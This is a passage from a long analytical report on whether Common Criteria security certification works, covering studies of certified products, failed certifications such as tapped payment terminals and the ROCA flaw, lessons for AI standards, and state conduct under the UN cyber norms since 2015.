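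The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, 16 of them through the ROCA flaw in Infineon's encryption software. They concluded that the industry seldom reports flaws through CVEs, and left smartcards out of the analysis. They were right to do so, because nearly all smartcards have high EALs and hardly any have CVEs. Including them would have produced a strong correlation between high EALs and few CVEs because flaws went unreported.

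As a result, the study provides little evidence about the deepest evaluations. A later paper, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), found that smartcards made up 72% of active certificates at EAL 4 or above. Laboratories and governments spend the most effort on these products, but CVE counts can't be used to judge them.

Even where vendors use CVEs, the counts partly measure how hard people look for flaws and how openly vendors report them. The last row of the table may be an example. The flaw remediation requirement covers how a vendor receives reports of flaws and distributes fixes, and products graded higher on it had slightly more known vulnerabilities. The researchers tested only for negative links and wrote that they had found no positive association. Yet their p-value for the number of vulnerabilities implies that a test for a positive link would have met their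 own significance threshold. Vendors with good procedures for handling flaws probably publish more of the flaws they find, which is a more likely explanation than the procedures creating flaws. If so, a longer list of CVEs can be a sign of better practice.

### What maintenance updates revealed

A vendor can extend a certificate to a patched version of a product through a maintenance update if the change is minor. Janovsky and colleagues looked for certified products that had acquired a vulnerability before such an update and read the 25 updates that discussed vulnerabilities.

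Some of the updates were worrying. In one, the vendor changed the user guidance to ensure that a vulnerable feature, switched off by default, stayed off, but apparently left the feature in the product. Another update fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. In several others, the vendor argued that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product and gave its reasons in an impact analysis that outsiders can't read.

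That last argument is sometimes legitimate, but the vendor decides what the evaluation covers. The researchers mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. A flaw in the camera's network interface could therefore fall outside the certificate and still matter a great deal to the owner.

In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, a 2014 study of 1,876 valid certificates, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier found that only 22% of certified products were under maintenance. Without chips and smartcards, the figure fell to about 15%. They asked whether a vendor who learns of a flaw should fix it and lose the certification, or keep selling the vulnerable certified version. They thought it obvious that vendors would fix the flaw.

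They then manually checked databases certified at EAL 4 with additions against the National Vulnerability Database. Of the maintained products, 25% had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of the unmaintained ones. This gap is far larger than any in the later study, but I would be careful with it. The paper gives no counts behind the percentages, and its chart of databases certified at this level under one version of the standard shows only thirteen products, several of them editions of Oracle's database. Maintained products may also have been newer, leaving less time for anyone to find flaws. For operating systems, the authors report that 22% of maintained products had known vulnerabilities but give no figure for unmaintained ones. They also say they don't claim that the flaws affected the certified configurations.

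Kaluvuri and colleagues found another obstacle to comparing products. On average, only 14% of certified products conformed to a protection profile, so two databases with the same EAL could have been certified against very different security claims, one set mainly about controlling access and the other about protecting stored data. The US scheme now requires products to match a profile exactly (Patel 2026, *SoK*), so more recent certificates should be easier to compare, at least in the United States.

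### Shared components

In their 2024 study, Janovsky and colleagues examined how certified products depend on one another. A smartcard maker that uses a certified chip doesn't have to evaluate the chip again, but must show that the card uses it as the chip's certificate requires. The maker's documents then cite that certificate. The researchers found 2,712 such citations among 5,394 products. They labelled 400 by hand and trained a program to sort the rest into references to reused components and references to earlier versions, with an error rate of about 10%.

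About 62% of smartcards reused another certified component, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components, all of them chips, were in 23% of valid smartcards. In an updated count in *sec-certs* (Matyas and Svenda, 2026), the top ten's share was 16%. Chip makers may have gained or lost customers, or the method may have changed, but the concentration is still high.

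To estimate how far a serious flaw could spread, the researchers examined every product that cited the most widely used component in each group of connected products. On average, a flaw in that component would probably expose about 70% of the group. The estimate is based on documents, and a product that cites the component may not use the faulty function. It also excludes the largest group, which had 707 products and was too big to check by hand.

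Reusing a chip that a specialist laboratory has examined closely is probably safer than having each card maker check a chip quickly, and the citations help people trace which cards need replacing if the chip has a flaw. But a mistake in one evaluation also passes into dozens of later certificates.

The citations also give rare evidence on whether national certification bodies apply comparable standards. The German and Dutch bodies require a certified component to be reassessed after 18 months if it is to go into another certified product. The researchers checked the components in smartcards against this limit and found some that were too old in 1% of Dutch cases, 19% of French, 23% of German and more than half of Spanish. The French figure fell to 4% for certificates issued since 2020. Some bodies may have reassessed components without publishing the new assessments, which could explain part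 of the difference. Still, the bodies evidently differed in practice on this point, even though CCRA members treat their certificates as equivalent.

The researchers confirmed only 14 products that used components whose certificates had already been archived. In one case, four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered, and the vendor quickly obtained new ones that drew on the old evaluation results. The researchers also saw vendors respond to a flaw by shrinking the certified part of the product instead of fixing the flaw. That can be reasonable for a component that can't be updated, but it makes the certificate look better without making the product safer.

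### Cost, delay and the missing data

Published figures on the cost and length of evaluations vary. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, an undated University of Texas lecture, puts an EAL 2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL 4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that a typical evaluation takes two years and costs $250,000. Patel, a former evaluator, still writes that evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

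Some of the variation in reported times comes from when people start counting. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco director says 10 to 18 months is common, while the head of a testing laboratory says two to four weeks is possible. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, vendors start counting when they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories start when they sign the contract. Vendors needed about six months on average just to write the required documents.

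Delays in evaluation can reduce security, because buyers may have to choose between an evaluated product and an up-to-date one. GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, and 18 had bought products evaluated under the US scheme. Ten of the 18 complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, but 15 also reported benefits, mostly help with purchasing decisions and better documentation.

The same report has perhaps the best evidence that evaluations improve products. Officials of the US scheme told the auditors that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. These intermediate effects are encouraging, but the officials were describing their own programme, and GAO doesn't report how serious the flaws were or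 whether the vendors would have found them anyway. A vendor could also withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation and leave it in the product.

GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the scheme was effective. The laboratories had records of their findings and the resulting fixes, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors, and the scheme had not collected the data. GAO recommended that the scheme consider publishing summary figures. The Defense Department agreed and said it had begun to gather some, but in 2007 it reported that a tight budget had forced it to concentrate on other changes. GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

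Critics took the lack of published evidence as a bad sign. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told GCN (2007) that the evidence so far suggested evaluations were a waste of time and resources, but that he would be very happy to see evidence to the contrary. He also complained that outsiders couldn't repeat an evaluation, and said that vendors who disliked one laboratory's answer were going to another. In Jackson's article, by contrast, Smith, a writer on evaluations, assumed that they produce more secure products and asked only whether vendors got enough for their money. Neither man had the figures needed to settle the question, though the laboratories had some of them on file.

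### What a decisive study would compare

A decisive study would compare evaluated products with similar unevaluated ones, using an equally thorough search for flaws in both. CVE counts don't reflect equally thorough searches, since researchers and attackers examine some products much more closely than others.

One way to measure the effect of certification would be to recruit vendors who want a certificate and pay for a random half to start evaluation immediately while the others wait. When the first group has finished, a separate team of testers could spend the same number of hours attacking each product as sold, without knowing which ones have certificates. They would record how serious each flaw is and whether it lies inside the evaluated part of the product. Flaws outside that part should count too, because attackers can exploit them just as well.

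About 100 products in each group could be enough for the study. If testers found an average of six serious flaws in products still waiting for evaluation, with a standard deviation of five, and evaluation removed two of them, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In 2006, five to seven products entered evaluation in the United States each month, so recruiting all 200 would have taken about three years. The main weakness is that vendors on the waiting list might improve their products while they prepare, which would make evaluation look less useful than it is.

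A cheaper study would compare two groups of vendors after the CCRA's rules changed in 2014. The change gave many vendors less reason to pay for EAL 4, but those who sold mainly in Europe, where governments still recognised that level, had more reason to continue. If serious flaws became more common in the first group's products than in the second's, this would suggest that the deeper evaluations had helped to reduce them. The evidence would be weaker than that from a randomised comparison, because the two groups sell to different customers and may have changed for other reasons. The study would still not measure the effect of evaluation at EAL 2, the level at which most mutual recognition now takes place.

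## Case studies of certification that failed

A few failures left enough documents to trace what went wrong, whereas counts of known flaws can't show how a bad product gets through an evaluation. British banks approved payment terminals that a laboratory had tested but no government body had certified. Smart-card chips with a high-level certificate contained a mathematical flaw for at least five years. The Orange Book scheme used government evaluators who took no money from vendors, but it still declined because evaluations were slow and few customers wanted the most secure products.

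### Payment terminals and a paperclip

In 2008, British payment terminals sent a shopper's PIN unencrypted to the bank card's chip for checking, and the chip sent back a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. Anyone who could listen to that connection could make a fake strip and use it, with the PIN, in a cash machine that didn't read chips.

Terminals therefore had to resist tampering. Visa approved a terminal only if defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug would set off an alarm, take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. APACS, the trade association of British banks, also had a Common Criteria protection profile that required terminals to detect a tapping device with high probability or respond to it automatically.

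In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used card terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 apiece. The Ingenico had a switch that tripped when someone opened the case, a mesh that detected drilling, and a processor sealed in a solid compound. It also had an unprotected compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's plastic wall and touched a point on the circuit board that carried the card's data. This left no external marks, and the compartment had room for a small recorder.

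Researchers tapped the Dione payment terminal by drilling a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushing a 4 cm needle into a connector. With some practice, attaching a tap to either the Dione or the Ingenico terminal took minutes. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme and read a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. Both models had Visa's approval, and the Ingenico had also passed the APACS evaluation.

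The designers of both terminals had put much of their effort into protecting the cryptographic keys of banks and merchants, which they did fairly well, but they left customers' data exposed. An industry insider who had helped design a closely related product told the researchers that the requirements for individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the system. The payment system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing and 810 from Visa, and no single document explained which parts had to protect which secrets.

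The banks had also made the terminals harder to secure by issuing cheaper cards that could not receive the PIN in encrypted form. This saved them perhaps $1 per card on 70 million accounts. They did not bear all the cost of that choice, because they routinely accused customers who disputed a transaction of negligence or even complicity.

Drimer and his co-authors doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. They described another attack, which they had not yet built, using a thin circuit inserted into the card slot to transmit the data to a nearby receiver. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal it tested, which is difficult when terminal makers pay for the testing.

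The case is weaker evidence of how much money people lost. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico before the research came out. APACS said that very few terminals in Britain had been compromised and that banks had detected the frauds quickly. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Neither statement shows what share of card fraud came from tapped terminals.

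### "Evaluated" but never certified

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to Visa, APACS, the manufacturers and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that also ran the country's certification body. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the laboratories would lose their licences. Visa and Ingenico did not answer. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, declined to withdraw the terminals and refused to name the laboratories. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation process that made reports public.

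GCHQ contradicted that last point. It said that members of the recognition arrangement have to publish reports on certified products, but that the Ingenico had never been certified. A laboratory had evaluated it using the Common Criteria, and APACS had then approved it based on a secret report. No government body had checked the laboratory's work or asked whether the security target made sense. GCHQ objected only if somebody falsely called a product "certified".

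APACS added that any decision to revoke the laboratory's licence was up to the certification body that had issued it, but would not say which country that body was in. The certification body, the only organisation with power to discipline the laboratory, may never have known that the evaluation took place.

Few people outside the industry could have been expected to notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Even the official portal listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". Murdoch and colleagues write that APACS kept to the word "evaluated" but that vendors still claimed certification. One of the Cambridge researchers had also seen expert witnesses for the banking industry rely in court on the claim that a terminal was "certified".

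GCHQ's distinction was correct, and it limits what the case proves about the Common Criteria, because the terminals had skipped certification, the step meant to catch careless laboratories. Still, the banks got the benefit of the name without that step. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and act against anyone who used it for a product that had not gone through the full process. This would have forced APACS to either submit the terminals for certification or stop using the name, though it would not by itself have made them safer. It also would not have affected Visa's approval, which both terminals had under Visa's own brand.

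Even a certificate issued after the full process can mislead if it covers only part of a product. IBM's 4758, a device that banks used to store cryptographic keys, held the highest grade under FIPS 140, an American standard for such equipment. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but left out the program that enforced the banks' rules on who could extract keys.

That program released its most valuable keys only after encrypting them under a 112-bit key, which has 2¹¹² possible values, far too many to search. But an attacker could have the device generate two 56-bit keys, find each by trying at most 2⁵⁶ values, and join them into one 112-bit key that the device accepted. The two searches together take at most 2⁵⁷ trials. The attacker could then export the other keys under this known key and decrypt them. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the search took two days in 2001.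 Anderson and Fuloria point out in *Certification and Evaluation* that most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate excluded this program.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

In the ROCA case, the certified part itself contained the flaw. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, gives each user a public key and a private one. The public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. If the primes are well chosen and of the usual size, no ordinary computer can come close to finding them. A software library from the German chipmaker Infineon chose primes that followed a pattern, which made them much faster to find.

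Researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, which later produced the sec-certs study, announced the flaw on 16 October 2017. Bernstein and Lange (2017) report in *Reconstructing ROCA* that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take less than three months on a single processor core. A 2,048-bit key would take about 141 years on a single core of a common type, but an attacker could divide the work among 1,000 cores and finish in about seven weeks. The attacker needs only the victim's public key, which people share freely.

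CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, reports that the flaw had been present since 2012 or earlier in devices certified at EAL 5 with additions. That level of evaluation is deeper than any CCRA members recognise. The certificate covered both the chip and its firmware, according to *ROCA* (2017), a blog post by the security company RSA.

The evaluators may never have tested the method for choosing primes, because the Common Criteria leave the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms to each national scheme. A laboratory may have checked thoroughly that the chip resisted physical attack and that the library matched its specification. A weak design would pass both checks if it was implemented faithfully.

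The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public, according to Entrust (2017), a company that sells digital certificates. The delay gave vendors time to prepare fixes before criminals learned of the flaw. In the meantime, customers depended on Infineon and its resellers to warn them.

One of those customers was Estonia, whose citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. People disagree about when its government found out. ERR News' *Ratas* reports that Andreas Lehmann, director of the company representing the card manufacturer Gemalto, said he had informed two Estonian agencies on 15 June. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas replied that the contract required a digitally signed written notice and that the state had received none. Both accounts may be true if Lehmann mentioned the problem informally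 and nobody saw how serious it was. But according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that neither Infineon nor Gemalto had told Estonia at all.

The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) says the researchers warned it directly on 30 August, almost seven months after Infineon had learned of the flaw. In *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), published on 5 September, RIA called the risk theoretical and said it had no evidence that anyone had misused a digital identity. According to a timeline in *Estonian eID article* (2017), from the digital rights group EDRi, RIA also said at this point that the risk was not enough to cancel the cards.

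By early November the government had changed its mind and suspended the affected cards. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) notes that the suspension covered cards issued up to 25 October, so Estonia had kept issuing flawed cards for almost two months after the researchers' warning. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, and RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) calls even this a negligible share of the worldwide impact. Spain also deactivated the digital certificates on identity cards produced since April 2015, and over 17 million might be affected, according to a Spanish news site.

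The certificates were of little use for finding the other products that contained Infineon's library, because a Common Criteria certificate identifies one product from one vendor. Those products included signature tokens and encryption devices that other companies sold under their own names, and chips that check a computer's operating system as it starts. Many of them presumably had no certificate, and an owner would not necessarily know whose chip was inside.

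CERT-EU, the European Union institutions' emergency team, therefore told organisations to ask their vendors or to test their keys with tools the researchers had published (*Security Advisory 2017-023*, 2017). The tools worked because the pattern in the primes leaves recognisable traces in the public key.

### The decline of the Orange Book

Orange Book evaluators had less reason to be lenient, since vendors did not choose or pay them, but vendors could not switch to other evaluators if the evaluation was slow. Anderson and Fuloria write that a vendor first needed a government sponsor and that an evaluation often took two to three years. Certified products therefore lagged well behind uncertified ones.

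Arguments about what the criteria meant caused part of the delay. Lipner recounts that an early draft had named real or planned products as examples for each class, but the final version left them out. Evaluators then had to decide, for instance, whether a channel between two running programs counted as a "named object" that needed access controls. They debated such questions with vendors in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

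By the mid-1980s, evaluators also wanted extensive design documents even for the lower security classes, for which the Orange Book required little. They argued, probably correctly, that they couldn't understand the products without these documents. But vendors hired people to write them for the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers did not use them.

The scheme's founders expected vendors to start at class C2 and move up. Insiders called B1, the next class, "training wheels" for the serious work at B2 and above. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998 were at B2 or higher, and some of those covered new versions of the same product. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consultancy founded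 by Steve Walker, the official behind the evaluation strategy.

Customers stayed away for several reasons. Systems rated B1 or higher had to label files by classification and stop programs from copying secret material into less secret files. Businesses did not need these controls, and the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system built on such rules was almost unusable for military email. In *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, Schneier also blames expensive testing, the small number of laboratories and ratings that did not suit civilian buyers.

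Government agencies did not insist on more either. The 1987 policy required only C2, which they could easily meet because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level. In 2014 the American successor scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good overall, though he allows that the international cooperation that grew out of it may yet change that.

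### How lenient laboratories win business

The Common Criteria addressed the queue for evaluations by licensing commercial laboratories, which vendors choose and pay. A vendor with a launch date to meet has a reason to prefer the least demanding laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business as a result.

Letting vendors choose their testing laboratory could let more flaws through. Suppose that three licensed laboratories miss 5%, 10% and 20% of serious flaws, and that vendors submit 300 products with ten serious flaws each. If the certification body assigns products at random, each laboratory tests about 100 of them, and together they miss about 50 + 100 + 200 = 350 of the 3,000 flaws, or 12%. If every vendor chooses the most lenient laboratory, it misses 600 flaws, or 20%, which is 250 more even though no laboratory's testing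 has become worse.

Mutual recognition can widen this gap. Suppose a fourth laboratory, in another member country, misses 30% of flaws and every member accepts its certificates. Random assignment among the four would miss about 16% of flaws, while free choice would miss 30% if vendors choose purely by lenience. Certification in every member country would then be only as strict as the weakest laboratory in any of them.

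Real vendors are less single-minded. They may not know which laboratory is the most lenient, and some will pay more for one that understands their product or will find embarrassing flaws before customers do. If half the vendors in the three-laboratory example shopped for lenience and the rest chose at random, the laboratories would miss about 16% of flaws. But strict laboratories may relax their standards to win back customers, which the example leaves out.

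Lenient certification can also attract so many dishonest applicants that certified products are worse than average. Anderson and Fuloria cite Ben Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, a private scheme that certified websites as trustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen ones, apparently because a certificate cost dishonest operators less than cleaning up their sites.

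Governments can revoke the licence of a careless laboratory, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no government that had done so. Drimer and colleagues suggest that agencies fear undermining confidence in the whole system and may not want to drive evaluation work abroad. One example from the late 1990s concerned digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany thought a French proposal insecure, but the French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result rather than publicly question a laboratory it had licensed.

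### The certifiers' defence and a proposed remedy

GCHQ's main defence was that a certification body counters any race to the bottom by taking a direct part in each evaluation that leads to a certificate. It also regarded removing a licence as a last resort, and argued that the lack of revocations could equally show that gentler supervision was working.

This is a serious answer. In the example above, the certification body would have to catch about 42% of the flaws that the lenient laboratory missed to bring the 20% of missed flaws under free choice down to the 12% under random assignment. A reviewer who reads reports can spot weak reasoning or a missing test, but will have more trouble spotting a flaw that the laboratory never came close to finding.

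No certification body reviewed the payment terminals, so that case isn't evidence for or against GCHQ's defence. ROCA is relevant evidence, because both the laboratory and the certifier missed the flaw. In the tachograph dispute, the British authorities had doubts but chose not to act on them, so the problem wasn't a lack of expertise.

Drimer and colleagues proposed giving certifiers a financial reason to be strict. The certification body, rather than the vendor or the laboratory, would pay anyone who found and responsibly disclosed a vulnerability in a certified product on which the public had to rely. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL 3 and $100,000 at EAL 4, so careless laboratories would cost their regulators money. The body could in turn require vendors to post a bond.

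If a product evaluated at EAL 4 has ten serious flaws, the laboratory that misses 20% of them would leave two, and its certification body could owe $200,000 in rewards. The laboratory that misses 5% would leave half a flaw on average, and its certification body could owe an average of $50,000. That difference is large enough for a certification body to notice. The payments would also create a record of what evaluators had missed, which neither side in the argument has now.

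Under the scheme, someone would have to decide what counts as a vulnerability, and vendors would have a new reason to keep risky features out of the evaluated part of a product. A government facing large bills might also stop issuing the deeper certificates. These problems seem manageable for narrow devices such as payment terminals, but harder for an operating system with many known bugs.

### Successes that nobody sees

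All these cases came to light because certification failed, and its successes are harder to see. Another chipmaker may well have proposed an equally bad way of choosing primes and dropped it when an evaluator objected. Outsiders would not know, because the vendor would have fixed the design before selling the chip and the laboratory would have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Researchers who write case studies also choose which cases to examine. Ross Anderson co-wrote all three Cambridge papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The terminal researchers say their results confirmed what they already suspected.

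Even so, a few cases can sometimes help us estimate how common a problem is. More than 200 types of terminal had been on sale in Europe, and the Cambridge group tested two. If only one type in ten had been this easy to tap, two types picked at random would both have failed 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The group picked popular models rather than random ones, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that such weaknesses were fairly common in terminals of that period. The same inference can't be made about firewalls or databases from these tests.

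### Baker's argument about AI standards

*Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, published by Microsoft in 2025, contains case studies from eight fields that might hold lessons for AI testing. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, wrote the one on cybersecurity. He starts with the shared computers of the 1960s, when many experts were sure that the way to protect secrets was to set security standards and test systems against them. Sixty years later, he writes, this is still the closest thing anyone has to an answer, but it is "at best a partial success". He discusses the failures in terms of politics and policy, and expects them to help explain how AI safety and security standards will succeed and fail.

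He also argues that a testing regime carries the "DNA" of the time when it was designed. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts in all eight fields agreed that early design choices are hard to undo or scale down later.

The Orange Book fits this argument well, because its higher classes kept requiring labels for classified files after it was clear that businesses would not use them. The tachograph dispute supports Baker's emphasis on politics, since the British government accepted a design it thought insecure. ROCA fits less well, because its cause was a mathematical weakness that specialists overlooked. Better politics would not obviously have exposed that weakness sooner, though it might have got the warning to Estonia faster.

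Baker knows of nothing better than standards for AI, so his history is not a case against them. Microsoft writes in its summary that in fast-changing fields such as cybersecurity, testing may serve more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. That is a reasonable reading of the record, but Microsoft sells AI products and would be subject to any enforcement.

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more hopeful about starting early. In an episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he says that engineers built the internet without security in mind, whereas governments can set standards for AI and new forms of encryption from the beginning. He also admits that measures of what works in cybersecurity are "very, very hard to come by", and advises organisations to let standards take them 80% or 90% of the way and then use their judgement.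 But governments that start early can misjudge what customers will buy, as the Pentagon did when it published the Orange Book before most of the products it described existed.

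## How states have behaved since agreeing the UN cyber norms

The eleven norms that UN experts wrote in 2015 have not stopped states from attacking infrastructure they had agreed to leave alone. American prosecutors and private investigators say that Russian military hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine three times since then. Governments have used the norms more as a standard to cite when objecting to an attack, and as a guide for building up their own defences. Nobody knows how many attacks states would have carried out without the norms.

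Nobody inspects how a state behaves online, so what outsiders know comes from victims, rivals and the states themselves.

### What states agreed to do

The UN report presents the norms as a single list, but they fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Subject | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Infrastructure | Not intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure that serves the public |
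| Restraint | Territory | Not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online |
| Restraint | Human rights | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| Cooperation | Stability | Work with other states on measures that make computer networks safer |
| Cooperation | Incidents | Consider all relevant information, including how sure it is of the culprit |
| Cooperation | Crime | Exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists |
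| Cooperation | Assistance | Respond when a state whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help |
| Protection | Own infrastructure | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| Protection | Supply chains | Take reasonable steps to keep products free of tampering and hidden functions |
| Protection | Vulnerabilities | Encourage people to report flaws responsibly and share remedies |
| Protection | Emergency teams | Not harm other states' emergency teams, or use its own for attacks |

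Some norms are narrower than they look. The infrastructure norm covers only intentional damage that violates the state's obligations under international law, so a government can argue that its target was lawful in war or that it never intended the damage. States also decide for themselves which infrastructure is critical. The territory norm covers only activity that a government knowingly allows. If a ransomware gang in one country locks a hospital's computers in another, the gang's government breaches the norm by knowingly letting it operate, but not by failing to notice it.

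### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998, on a Russian proposal. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) follows the talks through six groups of government experts and two working groups open to every member state. In 2010 the second expert group could report only that states lacked a shared understanding of norms and should keep talking. The third agreed in 2013 that international law applies online. The fourth, which met from July 2014 to June 2015, moved international law to a separate agenda item and wrote the eleven norms.

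That separation presumably helped, because the Russian, Chinese and American experts could agree on what states ought to do without settling what the law already required. But a fifth group broke up in 2017 without a report, largely over how international law applies. By 2021 a sixth had added guidance on how to carry out each norm.

The second working group met from 2021 to July 2025. No state openly opposed the norms. Most wanted to concentrate on applying them, while a smaller group that included Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted new norms or a binding treaty. In February 2024 the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, invited proposals for new norms. Some states and outside organisations sent proposals, including a few about AI, but none won enough support to enter the final report. The chair also drafted a checklist of practical actions for carrying out the existing norms, but states did not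 finish work on it.

The UN's Open-ended Working Group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The General Assembly endorsed it without a vote that December (UN General Assembly, *Open-ended Working Group*, 2025). The main result was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch, which follows UN talks on technology, recorded disappointment that the report had dropped references to humanitarian law but kept minority proposals for a binding convention. Meyer, a former diplomat writing for the foundation ICT4Peace, considers the forum progress but says that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the work on norms (*Global Cyber Security*, 2026).

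Earlier disagreements soon resurfaced in the new forum. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the forum's organisational session in March 2026 ended without an agenda for July or a decision on who should lead its two thematic groups. Russia and its supporters wanted every member state to approve the leaders by consensus. Most others were content to let the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, appoint them after consultations.

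The first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July 2026, settled most of these procedural questions. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) records that states adopted the agenda without objection. López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on capacity building. Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that all members should have chosen the leaders. Delegations also disagreed over objections that kept some outside organisations from taking part.

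The plenary heard 324 statements in five days but produced no new norm, finished checklist or procedure for examining a state's conduct. According to the UN's automatic transcript of her closing remarks, López asked delegations not to negotiate every word of her plan for the thematic groups. The groups' first meeting was due to start on 7 December 2026.

### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly welcomed the experts' report, attackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack, a second one on Kyiv's grid in December 2016, and the destructive program NotPetya. Russia denies such accusations. If the charges are right, the two power cuts are among the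 clearest possible breaches of the norm, because the attackers must have opened the circuit breakers at the three companies deliberately.

NotPetya spread in June 2017 through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It hit Ukrainian banks and ministries before reaching companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and a former White House adviser put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers plainly meant to cause harm in Ukraine, but they may not have meant to stop container terminals elsewhere. The word "intentionally" therefore gives them a partial defence for the harm outside Ukraine, however reckless they were. By corrupting an update, they also did the opposite of what the supply-chain norm recommends.

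The WannaCry worm raises the same difficulty. In May 2017 it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British and American governments blamed North Korea. A worm that spreads more or less at random may not be an intentional attack on hospitals, even though hospitals are a typical example of critical infrastructure.

War makes the norm harder to apply. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia. Russia could argue that a network serving the enemy's army is a lawful target and that the disruption to the turbines was a side effect. This argument may well be wrong, but the norms don't establish a body to rule on it.

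Some operations have caused no damage so far. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered American energy, water, transport and communications systems, in some cases at least five years earlier, to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States was placing code inside Russia's power grid. The infrastructure norm prohibits damage, but secretly preparing to cause it doesn't clearly breach the norm, and the UN norms don't cover ordinary espionage.

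Western governments have published the most detailed accusations, so the public record covers their adversaries more fully than it covers them. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) covers the debate on norms, in which Iran alleged that American and Israeli cyber operations had hit its critical infrastructure alongside military strikes. Russia called Ukraine the most brazen violator of the norms and said Ukrainian officials had boasted of attacks. Neither Iran nor Russia offered technical evidence in the debate, though that doesn't make the allegations false.

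Cuba argued in the same debate that the yearly rise in attacks shows voluntary norms are not enough. The rise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because criminals carry out many of the attacks, more equipment is online every year, and defenders detect more than they used to. Documented cases of what particular states did after 2015 are better evidence, though they don't show whether the norms led any government to cancel a planned operation.

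### Interface's study of European law

Restraint is harder to document than laws and institutions. In *A UN Effect?*, which the think tank Interface published a week before the plenary, Pawlak (2026) examined how European Union law and policy match the norms. He identified 55 measures inside the EU, as well as examples of aid to other countries in eight areas.

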